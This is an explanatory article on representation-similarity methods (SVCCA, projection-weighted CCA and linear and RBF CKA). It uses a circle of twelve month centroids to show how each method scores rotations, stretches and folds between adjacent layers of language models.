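# Comparing one input factor's geometry in adjacent layers with CKA, SVCCA and Procrustes alignment

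## One input factor seen in two layers

Representation comparison measures how alike two sets of activations are, where activations are the numbers a neural network computes on the way from its input to its output. Researchers use it to compare two networks, a network and a brain, or two layers of one network. A narrower use follows a single property of the input, such as the month named in a sentence, through two adjacent layers. As the month runs from January to December, the activations trace a shape in each layer, and researchers ask whether the network rotated the shape, stretched it, or bent it so that distant months meet. For this work they often use singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), centered kernel alignment (CKA) and Procrustes alignment. The methods are insensitive to different kinds of change, and their scores also depend on how the researcher constructs the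 shape.

### Layers and the residual stream

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. For every input, each layer outputs a list of numbers, the activation vector, which one can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Language models cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute one such vector per token in every layer. Most are transformers, in which a layer adds its output to the vector it receives. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's initial vector (its embedding) and the outputs of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

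Layers read from and write to the residual stream through linear maps, so rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix connected to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Single coordinates therefore have no fixed meaning, which is a reason to compare distances and angles instead. But the rotation must be the same for all layers. If the months lie in one plane at layer 10 and in another at layer 11, no shared rotation can remove the difference, and a later layer whose weights pick out the first plane will no longer read the months from it. Measures that ignore rotation are designed to leave out this difference.

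Each layer only adds to the residual stream, but this does not guarantee that adjacent layers look alike, so their similarity has to be measured. In *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, Song and Zhong (2023) fed random tokens to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The average length of the activation vector grew about elevenfold from the embedding to layer 1 and about 110-fold from the embedding to the final layer. The cosine between the embedding and the vector at any later layer was close to zero, meaning that the two were nearly perpendicular.

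The variance of a set of points is their mean squared distance from their average. Principal component analysis splits that variance among perpendicular directions. The first component is the direction along which the points spread most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. A high-variance direction is one with a large share of the total variance.

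### Building the shape

A factor is a property of the input that the researcher varies while holding the other properties fixed or averaging over them. Each value of the factor is a level. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides a convenient set of prompts, which ask Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, questions of the form "What month is four months after June?" The input month has twelve levels, and the offset, or number of months to add, runs from 1 to 95. Keeping only the questions in which the month number and offset sum to 96 or less leaves 1,074 prompts.

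To build the shape of the input month, a researcher runs all the prompts through the model and records the residual stream at the same token position, for instance the last token, in both layers. The next step is to average the vectors of all prompts that share a month:

μ(v) = (1/n) Σ h(x), summed over the n prompts x that name month v.

This gives twelve mean vectors per layer, called centroids. In calendar order, they form the factor manifold. Subtracting their average centres them at the origin. The layer's representation matrix has one row for each month's centred vector and one column for each coordinate of the stream. The twelve centred vectors span at most eleven dimensions, however wide the stream is.

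The rows must be in the same order in both matrices, because the methods match row 3 of one with row 3 of the other. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) note in their review, *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, that such measurements typically use paired data, meaning that both systems receive the same stimuli. If someone swapped April and October in only one matrix, the two sets of points would still coincide, but the comparison would show a change caused by the swap rather than by either layer.

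In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) applied the construction to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their factor was the number of characters since the last line break, with levels from 1 to 150. They averaged the layer 2 residual stream for each count, and six principal components captured 95 percent of the variance of the 150 mean vectors. Although a count is a single number, the mean vectors form a twisting curve. A linear probe (a regression that predicts the count from the activations) would not have revealed this curve, because the R² of 0.985 that such a probe reached after layer 1 could also occur if the counts lay along a straight line.

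In robot control, too, being able to read a value from the activations does not reveal the shape it traces in them. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines policies that turn camera images and instructions into movements. In one policy, the distance from gripper to target follows an L-shaped path along two nearly perpendicular directions, one for distances under 15 centimetres and one for larger distances. The paper defines the "realized geometry" of a concept as the path of the activations when only that concept varies and all others are fixed. A simulator makes it easy to vary one concept this way. With text, the usual substitute is to average over many contexts, which can give a different shape. For example, if the months form a circle in every context, but the circle is turned by 180 degrees in half of them, the twelve centroids all land on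 one point.

Averaging also requires every month to occur with the same offsets. In the set of 1,074 prompts that Todd and colleagues built for testing accuracy, January occurs with offsets 1 to 95 and December only with 1 to 84. The average offset is 48 for January and 42.5 for December, so the month centroids partly reflect the offset. Keeping only offsets 1 to 84 leaves 1,008 prompts in which every month occurs with every offset exactly once. No selection of prompts can vary the month while holding both the offset and the sum of month and offset fixed, because changing the month at a fixed offset changes the sum.

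### Month means, other means and the remainder

What does averaging throw away? Song and Zhong give a decomposition that makes the loss explicit. Their two factors are the position t of a token in its sequence and the sequence c that contains it, which they call the context. They write each activation as

h(c,t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c,t).

Here μ is the grand mean over everything, pos(t) is the mean over all sequences at position t, minus μ, and ctx(c) is the mean over all positions in sequence c, minus μ. The last term is the remainder, a safer name than "residual", which already has another meaning in transformers. The formula has the form of a two-way analysis of variance, the standard statistical method for separating the effects of two factors, with a vector in place of a single measured number. For the month prompts, activation = grand mean + month mean + offset mean + remainder,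 where the month means are the centred centroids. With balanced prompts, the variance of the full cloud of activations exactly equals the sum of the variances of the month means, the offset means and the remainder.

The share of the spread in activations that comes from one factor varies greatly between models. Song and Zhong divided the spread of the position means along their widest direction by the spread of all centred activations along theirs. They left out the first token of each sequence, which receives a large share of the attention and distorts the measurement. Averaged over layers, the ratio was 0.84 for GPT-2 and 0.14 for Llama 2 on the same web text. Within GPT-2 the ratio stayed above 0.97 up to layer 8, then fell to 0.48 at layer 11 and 0.075 at layer 12. In GPT-2's early layers, then, a comparison of full clouds that mix token positions is largely a comparison of position.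 Reading every prompt at the same position avoids this.

Song and Zhong also report that position means and context means point in nearly perpendicular directions, which would let a layer change one factor's shape without changing the other's. The average cosine was about 0.05 in GPT-2 but between 0.19 and 0.32 in Llama 2, so the directions are closer to perpendicular in GPT-2. They call the remainder "not negligible" and note that it contains information about the specific token.

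Comparing centroids and comparing the whole cloud measure different things, so they can give different results and both be correct. Suppose the month means lie on a circle of radius 1, and so have variance 1, while the offset means have variance 10 and the remainder has variance 9. The month then accounts for 5 percent of the cloud's variance. If the next layer scrambles the month means and leaves everything else unchanged, the centroids change completely but 95 percent of the cloud's variance stays the same. If the next layer instead preserves the circle and changes everything else, for instance because it computes the answer to the question, the centroids are identical but most of the cloud is different.

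Centroids have their own weakness, sampling error. If the remainder varies independently from prompt to prompt, the average of n prompts has an error of about the remainder's typical size divided by √n. With a remainder of variance 9 and 84 prompts per month, the error is 3/√84, or 0.33, compared with a distance of 0.52 between neighbouring months on the circle. With ten prompts per month, the error would be 0.95, and the circle would be hard to recognise.

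Todd and colleagues trained the model to bring its centroids closer to ideal circles. One term of the training objective pulled each centroid toward its target. A second term controlled the typical distance of individual prompts from their centroid, since centroids can sit exactly on target while the prompts scatter widely. Accuracy on the month questions rose from 36.3 to 73.3 percent. When they copied the trained model's activations into the original model only within the planes that the training had targeted, accuracy rose to just 37.3 percent. Copying the activations along the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the gain. Much of the change that mattered for the task was therefore outside the planes they had used to describe the factors.

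*Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole cloud of a concept's samples instead of a single mean. It fits a region defined by a central direction, the widest angle any sample makes with that direction, and the range of vector lengths. On average, the regions covered 94 percent of new samples of the same concept, but they were far worse at excluding other concepts. For concepts in pictures, only 50 to 55 percent of the samples inside a region belonged to the concept when members and non-members were equally common overall. Part of this overlap comes from the method, because the outermost sample sets the boundary. Still, clouds can overlap heavily even when their centres are distinct, and the order of the months around a circle is a property of the centres.

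### Rotation, stretch and fold

Judging whether a shape is right for months, or has lost something between two layers, requires a description of the factor that doesn't depend on any network. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, define a feature as a metric space, a set of values with a distance between any two of them. Years form an interval, and the distance between two years is their difference. Dates form a circle of 365 days, and the distance between two dates is the shorter way round. The corresponding distance between months i and j is min(|i − j|, 12 − |i − j|), so January is one step from December and six from July.

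The definition separates two standards of faithfulness. A representation has the same topology as the feature if the match between values and points is one-to-one and continuous in both directions, so a circle becomes a closed loop of any shape. To preserve geometry, lengths along the shape must also be proportional to distances in the feature. Modell and colleagues tested both standards on the years of the twentieth century in layer 7 of GPT-2 small. The years were almost perfectly ordered along the curve (Spearman rank correlation over 0.99), but recent years lay further apart than early ones. When they replaced each year with the logarithm of 2019 minus the year, distances along the curve matched distances on the new scale with a correlation of 0.99. They chose that scale after seeing the first result, so the fit is more a description than a test. They also show that the usual two-dimensional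 plot can mislead, because it hides how the loop of months in layer 8 of Mistral 7B bends through a third principal component.

For two layers with representation matrices X and Y, three kinds of change need names.

A rotation preserves all distances and angles between points. We write it as Y = XQ, where Q is an orthogonal matrix, meaning its columns are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. Here, rotations also include reflections and moves into a different plane of the stream.

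A stretch is a linear change, Y = XM, that scales some directions more than others and so turns a circle into an ellipse. Any matrix M amounts to a rotation, a separate scaling along each perpendicular axis, and a second rotation, so a linear map can only turn and stretch a shape. It can merge points only when a scaling factor is zero, which flattens the shape.

A fold is a nonlinear change that bends the shape or brings distant parts of it together. Bending alone keeps the topology and can also keep lengths along the shape, as bending a wire does. Merging two levels destroys the one-to-one match, and no later layer can then distinguish those levels using the centroids alone.

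A stretch is clearly distinct from a fold only when the points lie in few dimensions. If the twelve centroids span all eleven dimensions available to them, some matrix M maps them to any other centred arrangement of twelve points, so every fold also counts as a stretch. In practice, some of those dimensions hold so little variance that sampling error is much larger, and a matrix that magnifies them a hundredfold explains little.

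### Twelve months on a circle

A small example with exact coordinates makes the later methods easier to check by hand. In layer A the twelve months sit evenly on a circle of radius 1, at the points (cos t, sin t). January has t = 0 and each following month adds 30 degrees. All other coordinates are zero. The next layer can take one of four forms:

1. The circle turns into another plane, so that the months sit at (0, 0, cos t, sin t).
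2. One axis stretches threefold, to (3 cos t, sin t).
3. The circle folds over, to (|cos t|, sin t), so that its left half lands on its right half.
4. The circle winds round twice, to (cos 2t, sin 2t).

The distances between a few pairs of months distinguish the cases. The last column gives the variance along the two axes in use, after centring.

| Layer | January to February | January to July | April to October | Distinct points | Variance on the two axes |
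|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 1, turned | 0.52 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 2, stretched | 0.64 | 6 | 2 | 12 | 4.5 and 0.5 |
| 3, folded | 0.52 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 0.11 and 0.5 |
| 4, wound twice | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

In case 2, one direction holds 90 percent of the variance, but the order of the months is intact. Cases 3 and 4 both map January and July to the same point, but they pair the other months differently. Folding pairs February with June and March with May, and leaves April and October unpaired. Winding twice pairs every month with the one six months away, and the resulting six points are again evenly spaced around a circle.

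No matrix can produce case 3 or case 4 from layer A. January and July are opposite points in layer A, x and −x, and a linear map sends opposite points to opposite points, so it can make them coincide only by sending both to the origin. But they coincide at (1, 0) in case 4 and, after centring, at (0.38, 0) in case 3.

All four cases assume that the old circle is gone, which is a strong assumption for a residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that information persists in the stream unless another layer actively deletes it, and they saw hints that some components do this. A layer that only added the double winding in two unused coordinates would produce (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t). January and July would still be 2 apart, and all twelve months would remain distinct. To merge January and July, the layer must also cancel the circle it received.

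## SVCCA in 2017 and 2018

If the circle of months rotates into another plane between two layers, coordinate 1 of one layer does not correspond to coordinate 1 of the next. Statisticians faced this problem long before neural networks, because they often had to relate two sets of different kinds of measurements. In *Relations Between Two Sets of Variates*, Hotelling (1936) looked for relations that stay the same when the measurements in each set are replaced with weighted sums of those measurements. SVCCA applies his solution, canonical correlation, to the layers of a network.

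### Canonical correlation

In one of Hotelling's examples, 140 seventh-graders took two reading tests and two arithmetic tests, one of "speed" and one of "power" in each subject. The strongest correlation between a single reading score and a single arithmetic score was 0.24. Hotelling then found the weighted sum of reading scores and the weighted sum of arithmetic scores that correlate most strongly with each other. Their correlation, called the first canonical correlation, was 0.39, and both sums gave speed and power weights of opposite sign. The second canonical correlation is the highest correlation between weighted sums that are uncorrelated with the first pair. It was 0.07, less than its standard error of 0.08, so Hotelling saw evidence of only one component common to reading and arithmetic.

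For two layers, the measurements are the columns of the representation matrices X and Y. The first canonical correlation is the largest correlation that any weights w and s can produce between Xw and Ys, which are lists with one number per input or level. Whitening both matrices yields all the canonical correlations at once:

Q_X = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2) and Q_Y = Y(YᵀY)^(−1/2).

The canonical correlations are the singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y. The researcher first drops any direction with no variance, since otherwise the inverse does not exist. Whitening gives all remaining directions equal variance, so a direction that had a millionth of the variance counts as much as the one that had the most.

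### SVCCA step by step

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, treat a neuron, which is one coordinate of a layer, as the list of its outputs on n inputs. That makes it a vector in n-dimensional space. The layer is the subspace that its neurons span, that is, every list of n numbers that one can build as a weighted sum of neurons. Two layers with different numbers of neurons are then subspaces of the same space, and one can compare them in three steps:

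1. Truncate. In each layer separately, keep the fewest principal components that together explain 99 percent of the variance. The singular value decomposition, which gives the method half its name, supplies the components.
2. Correlate. Compute the canonical correlations ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ … between the two sets of kept components.
3. Average. The score is (ρ₁ + … + ρₖ)/k, where k is the number of components in the smaller set.

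A survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), lists the mean squared correlation as the other standard summary, but SVCCA uses the plain mean.

Raghu and colleagues justify the truncation with an example. Layer A has 50 dimensions. Layers B and C have 200 each, of which 50 match A perfectly. B's other 150 dimensions are noise, while C's other 150 carry useful content. Canonical correlation gives the same result for A and B as for A and C, although A captures everything useful in B but only a quarter of what is in C. If the noise has little variance, truncation removes it from B and leaves C intact.

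In the twelve-month example, truncation changes nothing, because each axis holds at least 10 percent of the variance in every version of the next layer. If the circle rotates into another plane, the two coordinates are still cos t and sin t, so both canonical correlations and their mean are 1. If one axis stretches threefold, the mean is still 1, because 3 cos t correlates perfectly with cos t. In the folded layer, sin t is unchanged but |cos t| is uncorrelated with both original coordinates, so the correlations are 1 and 0 and the mean is 0.5. When the circle winds round twice, cos 2t and sin 2t are uncorrelated with both cos t and sin t, so the mean is 0. A score of 0 rules out only a linear relation between the layers, since each month's position in layer A still determines its position in the next layer exactly.

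### Projection weighting

Averaging gives every canonical direction the same importance. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, found a reason to doubt this when they compared layers during training with the same layers at the end. Many of the correlations were still changing after the network's performance had levelled off. The 100 directions that had settled best early in training stayed stable, while the 100 that had settled least kept drifting, and Morcos and colleagues took the drifting ones to be noise. They replaced the mean with a weighted mean:

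similarity = Σ αᵢρᵢ, with αᵢ proportional to Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|.

Here hᵢ is the first layer's i-th canonical variable (the list Xw for the i-th pair of weights, scaled to length 1), xⱼ is the output list of neuron j, and the weights in the weighted mean add up to 1. A direction gets a large weight in this mean if it accounts for much of the neurons' output. In a test with 200 artificial neurons and 2,000 data points, Morcos and colleagues varied how many dimensions two layers shared and filled the rest with weak noise. As the shared part shrank, the plain mean increasingly understated it. SVCCA did better, and the weighted mean was the most stable.

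The weights come from only one of the layers, so the score depends on which layer goes first. For the folded months, the score is 0.5 with weights from the circle and 0.68 with weights from the folded layer, where sin t has the larger spread. The sum over neurons also makes the weights depend on the choice of axes. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) list this measure as one whose value can change under rotation. They also show that squaring both the overlaps and the correlations turns the measure into the R² of an ordinary linear regression, which does not change under rotation.

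### What the two papers reported

Raghu and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and compared every layer at several stages of training with every layer of the finished network. Layers near the input reached their final form first, though the very top layers were an exception to the pattern. They then froze the lower layers one after another during training, which saved computation and, in their runs, also improved accuracy on new images. In a layer of 512 neurons, keeping only the first 25 SVCCA directions preserved nearly the full accuracy.

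They found that a batch normalization layer scored almost 1 against the layer before it. Batch normalization shifts and rescales each coordinate to a standard mean and variance, which does not affect canonical correlation itself. However, the rescaling changed which directions made up 99 percent of the variance, so the truncation step lowered the score slightly. They also saw stripes of high similarity to earlier layers in a residual network, whose skip connections add a block's input to its output much as a transformer's do. A high score between neighbouring layers can therefore come from the architecture rather than from what the network has learned.

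Morcos and colleagues mostly compared the same layer across separately trained networks. Some of their CIFAR-10 networks learned the true labels, and others memorised a fixed set of random labels. Early layers were equally similar in both groups, but in later layers the networks trained on true labels resembled each other more. Wider networks also converged to more similar solutions, and test accuracy correlated at −0.96 with the distance between networks. In recurrent language models, which read text one token at a time, layers near the input again settled first. For a deeper model, that result changed noticeably when they used the plain mean of the correlations, so the method of combining them can affect the conclusion.

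### The case for ignoring stretches

Canonical correlations do not change under any invertible linear change, Y = XA with an invertible matrix A. These changes include rotations and stretches that flatten nothing. The argument for this invariance starts from the next layer, which computes σ(XW + β), where W holds its weights, β is a constant and σ is a nonlinear function. Replacing X by XA and W by A⁻¹W leaves the output the same, because XAA⁻¹W = XW. On this view, a change that the next layer's weights can undo does not alter what the layer represents.

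A score of 1 therefore cannot distinguish a rotation from a stretch, which is half of the question when comparing one factor in two layers. The weights of a trained model are also already fixed, so the argument that other weights could undo the stretch describes a different network from the one under study. If an axis of the month circle shrinks a hundredfold, the actual next layer receives a flattened circle. In a transformer, every later layer that reads the residual stream would need different weights to correct for this.

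Kornblith and colleagues add evidence that scale matters. Gradient descent learns fastest along high-variance directions, at least in linear networks, so stretching a layer's input changes how training proceeds. Networks trained from different random starting weights also develop similar large principal components, which would be unlikely if the scale of directions were arbitrary. Kornblith and colleagues also found consistent differences in scale between the attention and feed-forward sublayers of transformers that translate English into German. Canonical correlations are the same before and after the operation that rescales each channel, so they cannot detect these differences.

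### The truncation trap

Truncation makes variance matter again, but only in determining whether a direction is kept. Suppose a layer represents the months on the ellipse (10 cos t, sin t). The variances along the two axes are 50 and 0.5, so the first component accounts for 100/101 of the total, or 99.01 percent. That satisfies the 99 percent rule, so SVCCA drops the second axis and compares a line instead of the closed loop. On this line February and December coincide, as do March and November. With a stretch of 9.9 instead of 10, the first component would account for 98.99 percent and SVCCA would keep both axes.

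This error can make the score too high or too low. If the next layer is (10 cos t, |sin t|), it has folded the ellipse and actually merged February with December, but SVCCA still gives 1 because truncation leaves only cos t in both layers. If the next layer is (cos t, 10 sin t), a linear map connects the two ellipses and no information is lost, but the score is 0 because truncation keeps cos t in one layer and sin t in the other. Kornblith and colleagues note that SVCCA is invariant to linear changes only if the retained subspace stays the same.

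| From | To | Mean canonical correlation | SVCCA at 99% | Projection-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Turned circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circle | Stretched threefold | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circle | Folded | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Circle | Wound twice | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (10 cos t, sin t) | (10 cos t, \|sin t\|) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.91 |
| (10 cos t, sin t) | (cos t, 10 sin t) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The projection-weighted scores use weights from the layer in the "From" column. In the fifth row, the weighting reduces the effect of the fold, but the effect is still visible.

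The 99 percent threshold is ambiguous. The main text of *SVCCA* refers to variance, which is proportional to the square of a singular value, but the formula in its appendix sums the singular values without squaring them. By that formula, the long axis of the ellipse holds 10/11, or 91 percent, so both axes stay. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, give about 95 percent as a typical threshold. At that level, a stretch of 4.4 is enough to remove an axis.

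When a researcher compares full clouds of activations instead of centroids, truncation can remove the factor being studied. If the months account for less than 1 percent of the cloud's variance, the 99 percent rule can discard their entire circle, and the score then reflects only other variation in the activations.

### Twelve centroids in 4,096 dimensions

Without truncation, there is a more basic problem. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure unchanged by every invertible linear map is uninformative once a layer has at least as many coordinates as there are data points. Suppose two layers each represent the same n data points in p dimensions, with p at least n, and no point in either layer is a weighted sum of the others in that layer. Adding p − n vectors to each layer's points completes a basis, a set of p vectors from which every vector in the space can be written as a unique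 weighted sum. Some invertible matrix A maps the first basis to the second, taking each data point's vector in the first layer to its vector in the second. Because the measure does not change under A, both layers get the same score against any third layer, whatever their shapes.

The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, but the twelve month centroids sum to zero after centring, so they span at most eleven. If they span all eleven in both layers, the neurons' values across the months span the same space in each layer, which contains every list of twelve numbers that sums to zero. All canonical correlations are therefore 1, and they would still be 1 if someone shuffled the months in one layer or replaced that layer's centroids with random vectors.

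The scores of 0.5 and 0 for the fold and the double winding depend on all the other coordinates being exactly zero, but real centroids have sampling error in thousands of coordinates. After whitening, even a tiny error counts as much as the circle, and the mean correlation becomes 1 in all four cases.

Truncation avoids this result only if it leaves few components, and even then chance agreement is high. If two unrelated layers each keep k components of the twelve centroids, the mean squared canonical correlation is k/11 on average, or 0.55 for six components. With eight components in each layer, at least five correlations must equal 1, because two eight-dimensional subspaces of an eleven-dimensional space share at least five dimensions. A sensible check is to shuffle the month labels in one layer many times and count how often the shuffled score reaches the real one.

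The theorem still applies when individual prompts replace centroids, because the balanced set of month questions has only 1,008 prompts, far fewer than 4,096. Reducing the mean squared correlation of two unrelated full-width layers to 0.1 would take about 41,000 prompts.

SVCCA stayed in use even though it did poorly at matching corresponding layers of separately trained networks in tests by Kornblith and colleagues. Maheswaranathan and colleagues applied it to 2,880 recurrent networks for each of three tasks. In one task, the networks had to remember three binary values. Their activity traced the corners of a cube in every architecture, but SVCCA still separated the networks by architecture. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also found that a trained and an untrained network of the same architecture can score as more similar than two trained networks of different architectures, so a high score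 is weak evidence that two networks work the same way.

In 2026, researchers computed SVCCA and CKA for the layers of a small vision transformer, which processes image patches as tokens. Both scores fell during training, which the researchers interpreted as the layers becoming more specialised. Stretching a layer's representation can lower SVCCA only by changing which components pass the threshold. The number of components kept in each layer would therefore help show whether the layers' linear content had diverged or only the selection of components had changed.

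## Centered kernel alignment in 2019

Canonical correlation cannot distinguish between shapes when a layer has more coordinates than data points. Kornblith and colleagues therefore measured how similar each pair of inputs is within each layer, then compared the two layers' sets of similarities instead of their coordinates. The resulting score is called centered kernel alignment (CKA).

### Two tables of dot products

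The similarities between months within a layer form the 12 × 12 table XXᵀ. The entry in row i and column j is the dot product of the centred vectors for months i and j. In layer A, where the months lie on a circle of radius 1, January has a dot product of 1 with itself, 0.87 with February, 0 with April and −1 with July. The next layer's table, YYᵀ, is also 12 × 12, however many coordinates the layer has.

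To compare the tables, one writes each as a list of 144 numbers and takes the cosine between the two lists:

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖).

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the products, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 when one table is a positive multiple of the other.

The same number has a second form, which uses coordinates instead of months. Since ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ‖YᵀX‖², where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries,

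CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

The matrix YᵀX has one entry for every pair of coordinates, one from each layer, measuring how the two vary together across the months. The score lies between 0 and 1. Because its numerator is the sum of the squares of these entries, it is 0 only if every coordinate of one layer is uncorrelated with every coordinate of the other. The first form takes less computation for twelve centroids, and the second takes less when there are more inputs than coordinates. For the 75,804 tokens that Kornblith and colleagues used in one experiment, the table of dot products would have 5.7 billion entries.

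Statisticians have known this formula since the early 1970s, when Escoufier introduced it as the RV coefficient. Josse and Holmes (2013) review its history in *Tests of independence and Beyond*. For centred matrices, RV and linear CKA are identical. Ecologists, food scientists and neuroscientists use RV, but researchers working on kernel methods seem to have overlooked it. Josse and Holmes list two properties that help interpret the score. If each matrix has a single column, RV is the squared correlation r², so a score of 0.25 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. One can also compute the score from squared distances, because subtracting the row and column means from a table of squared distances and multiplying by −1/2 gives the table of dot products. CKA therefore compares the distances between months in one layer with those in the other.

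### Variance as a weight

An expansion that Kornblith and colleagues derived makes clear what affects the score. The table XXᵀ has eigenvectors uᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ. Each eigenvector is a pattern across the months, a list of twelve numbers proportional to the months' positions along one principal component and scaled to length 1. Its eigenvalue is twelve times the variance along that component. With primes for the second layer,

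CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ λ′ⱼ ⟨uᵢ, u′ⱼ⟩² / √(Σᵢ λᵢ² · Σⱼ λ′ⱼ²).

This formula does not use the directions of the components in the residual stream, so rotating a layer's activations does not change the score. Multiplying all activations by the same constant does not change it either, because the constant cancels. A layer that moved every month one place forward around the circle would also score 1, since this is a rotation by 30 degrees.

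Kornblith and colleagues point out that a measure invariant to both rotations and separate rescalings of single coordinates must be invariant to every invertible linear transformation, since any such transformation is a combination of the two. The theorem about wide layers would apply to such a measure, but it does not apply to CKA, because rescaling coordinates separately can change CKA's value.

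The mean squared canonical correlation adds up the same squared overlaps ⟨uᵢ, u′ⱼ⟩², but doesn't weight them by the eigenvalues. CKA weights each overlap by the product of the two variances. A shared pattern with a tenth of the largest variance in each layer contributes a hundredth as much as one with the largest variance in both, so a few large components can dominate the score.

Canonical ridge analysis, a regularised form of canonical correlation, interpolates between the two measures by replacing the weight λ with λ/(λ + κ). At κ = 0 all directions count equally, as in canonical correlation. As κ grows, the weights become proportional to the variances, and after suitable normalisation the score approaches linear CKA. Kornblith and colleagues decided against intermediate values because choosing κ by cross-validation takes a lot of computation and the chosen value would depend on the sample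 size.

### The month circle again

In layer A, XᵀX has two 6s on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so ‖XᵀX‖ = 8.49. If the circle rotates into another plane, the dot products between its points don't change, so CKA is 1.

If one axis stretches threefold, the matching coordinates of X and Y have dot products of 18 and 6, whose squares add up to 360. YᵀY has 54 and 6 on its diagonal, so its Frobenius norm is 54.3. The norm of XᵀX is 8.49, so the linear CKA score is 360/(8.49 × 54.3) = 0.78.

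If the circle folds over, only the unchanged sin t contributes to the numerator, which is 36. YᵀY has 1.36 and 6 on its diagonal and a size of 6.15, so the score is 36/(8.49 × 6.15) = 0.69. If the circle winds round twice, nothing contributes to the numerator, so the score is 0.

The fold scores lower than the stretch here, but this is not always so, and a single CKA score is not enough to tell whether a layer stretched a shape or folded it. If the next layer keeps the circle's two coordinates and adds a third, 1.06 cos 2t, the circle bends into the shape of a saddle's rim, and the score is 0.78, the same as for the stretch. If the layer instead moves January and February to their midpoint, then March and April, and so on, only six distinct points remain, but the score is 0.93. A linear change can score far lower. CKA between the ellipses (10 cos t, sin t) and (cos t, 10 sin t) is 0.02, although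 a matrix converts either into the other.

Kornblith and colleagues describe a more detailed comparison, which multiplies each eigenvector of one layer's table by the other layer's table and records how much its length and direction change. For the stretched circle, the cos t pattern grows by a factor of 54 and the sin t pattern by a factor of 6, and neither changes direction, as expected from a stretch along these axes. For the folded circle, the cos t pattern disappears and the sin t pattern grows by a factor of 6. The result would be the same if the layer had flattened the circle to the line (0, sin t). Detecting the fold also requires starting from the folded layer's eigenvectors, one of which, |cos t| after centring, has no counterpart in layer A.

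### The RBF kernel and its bandwidth

The dot product is only one way to measure the similarity of two inputs. A kernel is a function that assigns a similarity to any pair of points and satisfies certain mathematical conditions. CKA accepts any kernel, provided that one subtracts row and column means from the tables before comparing them. The usual alternative to the dot product is the radial basis function (RBF) or Gaussian kernel,

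k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2σ²)).

The RBF kernel equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fixed fraction of the median distance between the inputs' activations in each layer, so that scaling all of a layer's activations by the same factor does not change the score.

The median distance between months on the circle is 1.41. With a kernel bandwidth of 0.8 times the median, neighbouring months have a similarity of 0.90 and opposite months 0.21, so the similarities reflect distances around the whole circle. With a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median, neighbours have a similarity of 0.19 and months two steps apart only 0.002, so the kernel captures little more than which months are neighbours.

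A wide Gaussian kernel gives nearly the same result as the dot product. For large σ, the exponential is approximately 1 − ‖x − y‖²/(2σ²), and centering removes the 1 and turns the squared distances into dot products. *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (2026) puts the remaining difference from linear CKA at order 1/σ², so doubling a large σ reduces it to about a quarter. The change to nearly linear behavior begins when σ is about equal to the largest distance between points, which for the month circle is 1.4 times the median distance.

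Each month's place on the circle determines its place in the double winding, and RBF CKA might reflect this because its kernel is nonlinear. RBF CKA between the two is 0.19 at a fraction of 0.8 and 0.63 at 0.2, compared with 0 for linear CKA. But the higher score comes mostly from the narrow kernel, which gives each month little similarity to any other. Both tables then have ones on the diagonal and small numbers almost everywhere else, so they are similar for any two layers. Shuffling the months of the double winding at random would give 0.65 on average, slightly more than the correct order gives. Two copies of the circle, with the months shuffled in one of them, would average 0.94.

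The linear and RBF kernels often lead to similar conclusions. Kornblith and colleagues found this in most of their experiments and used the linear kernel by default. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) compared 64 vision models using linear CKA and RBF CKA with σ = 0.2, and the model pairs' average scores were highly correlated between the two kernels. That result comes from large sets of varied images, so it is weak evidence that the kernels will agree on twelve points on a curve, where the choice of bandwidth can move a score from 0.19 to 0.63.

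### Matching layers across networks

Similarity measures are hard to judge without a known correct answer, so Kornblith and colleagues proposed a test that has one. They trained ten convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, all with the same ten-layer architecture but different random starting weights. For every layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer at the same depth. They excluded the output layer, which left nine candidates, so random guessing would be right 11 percent of the time.

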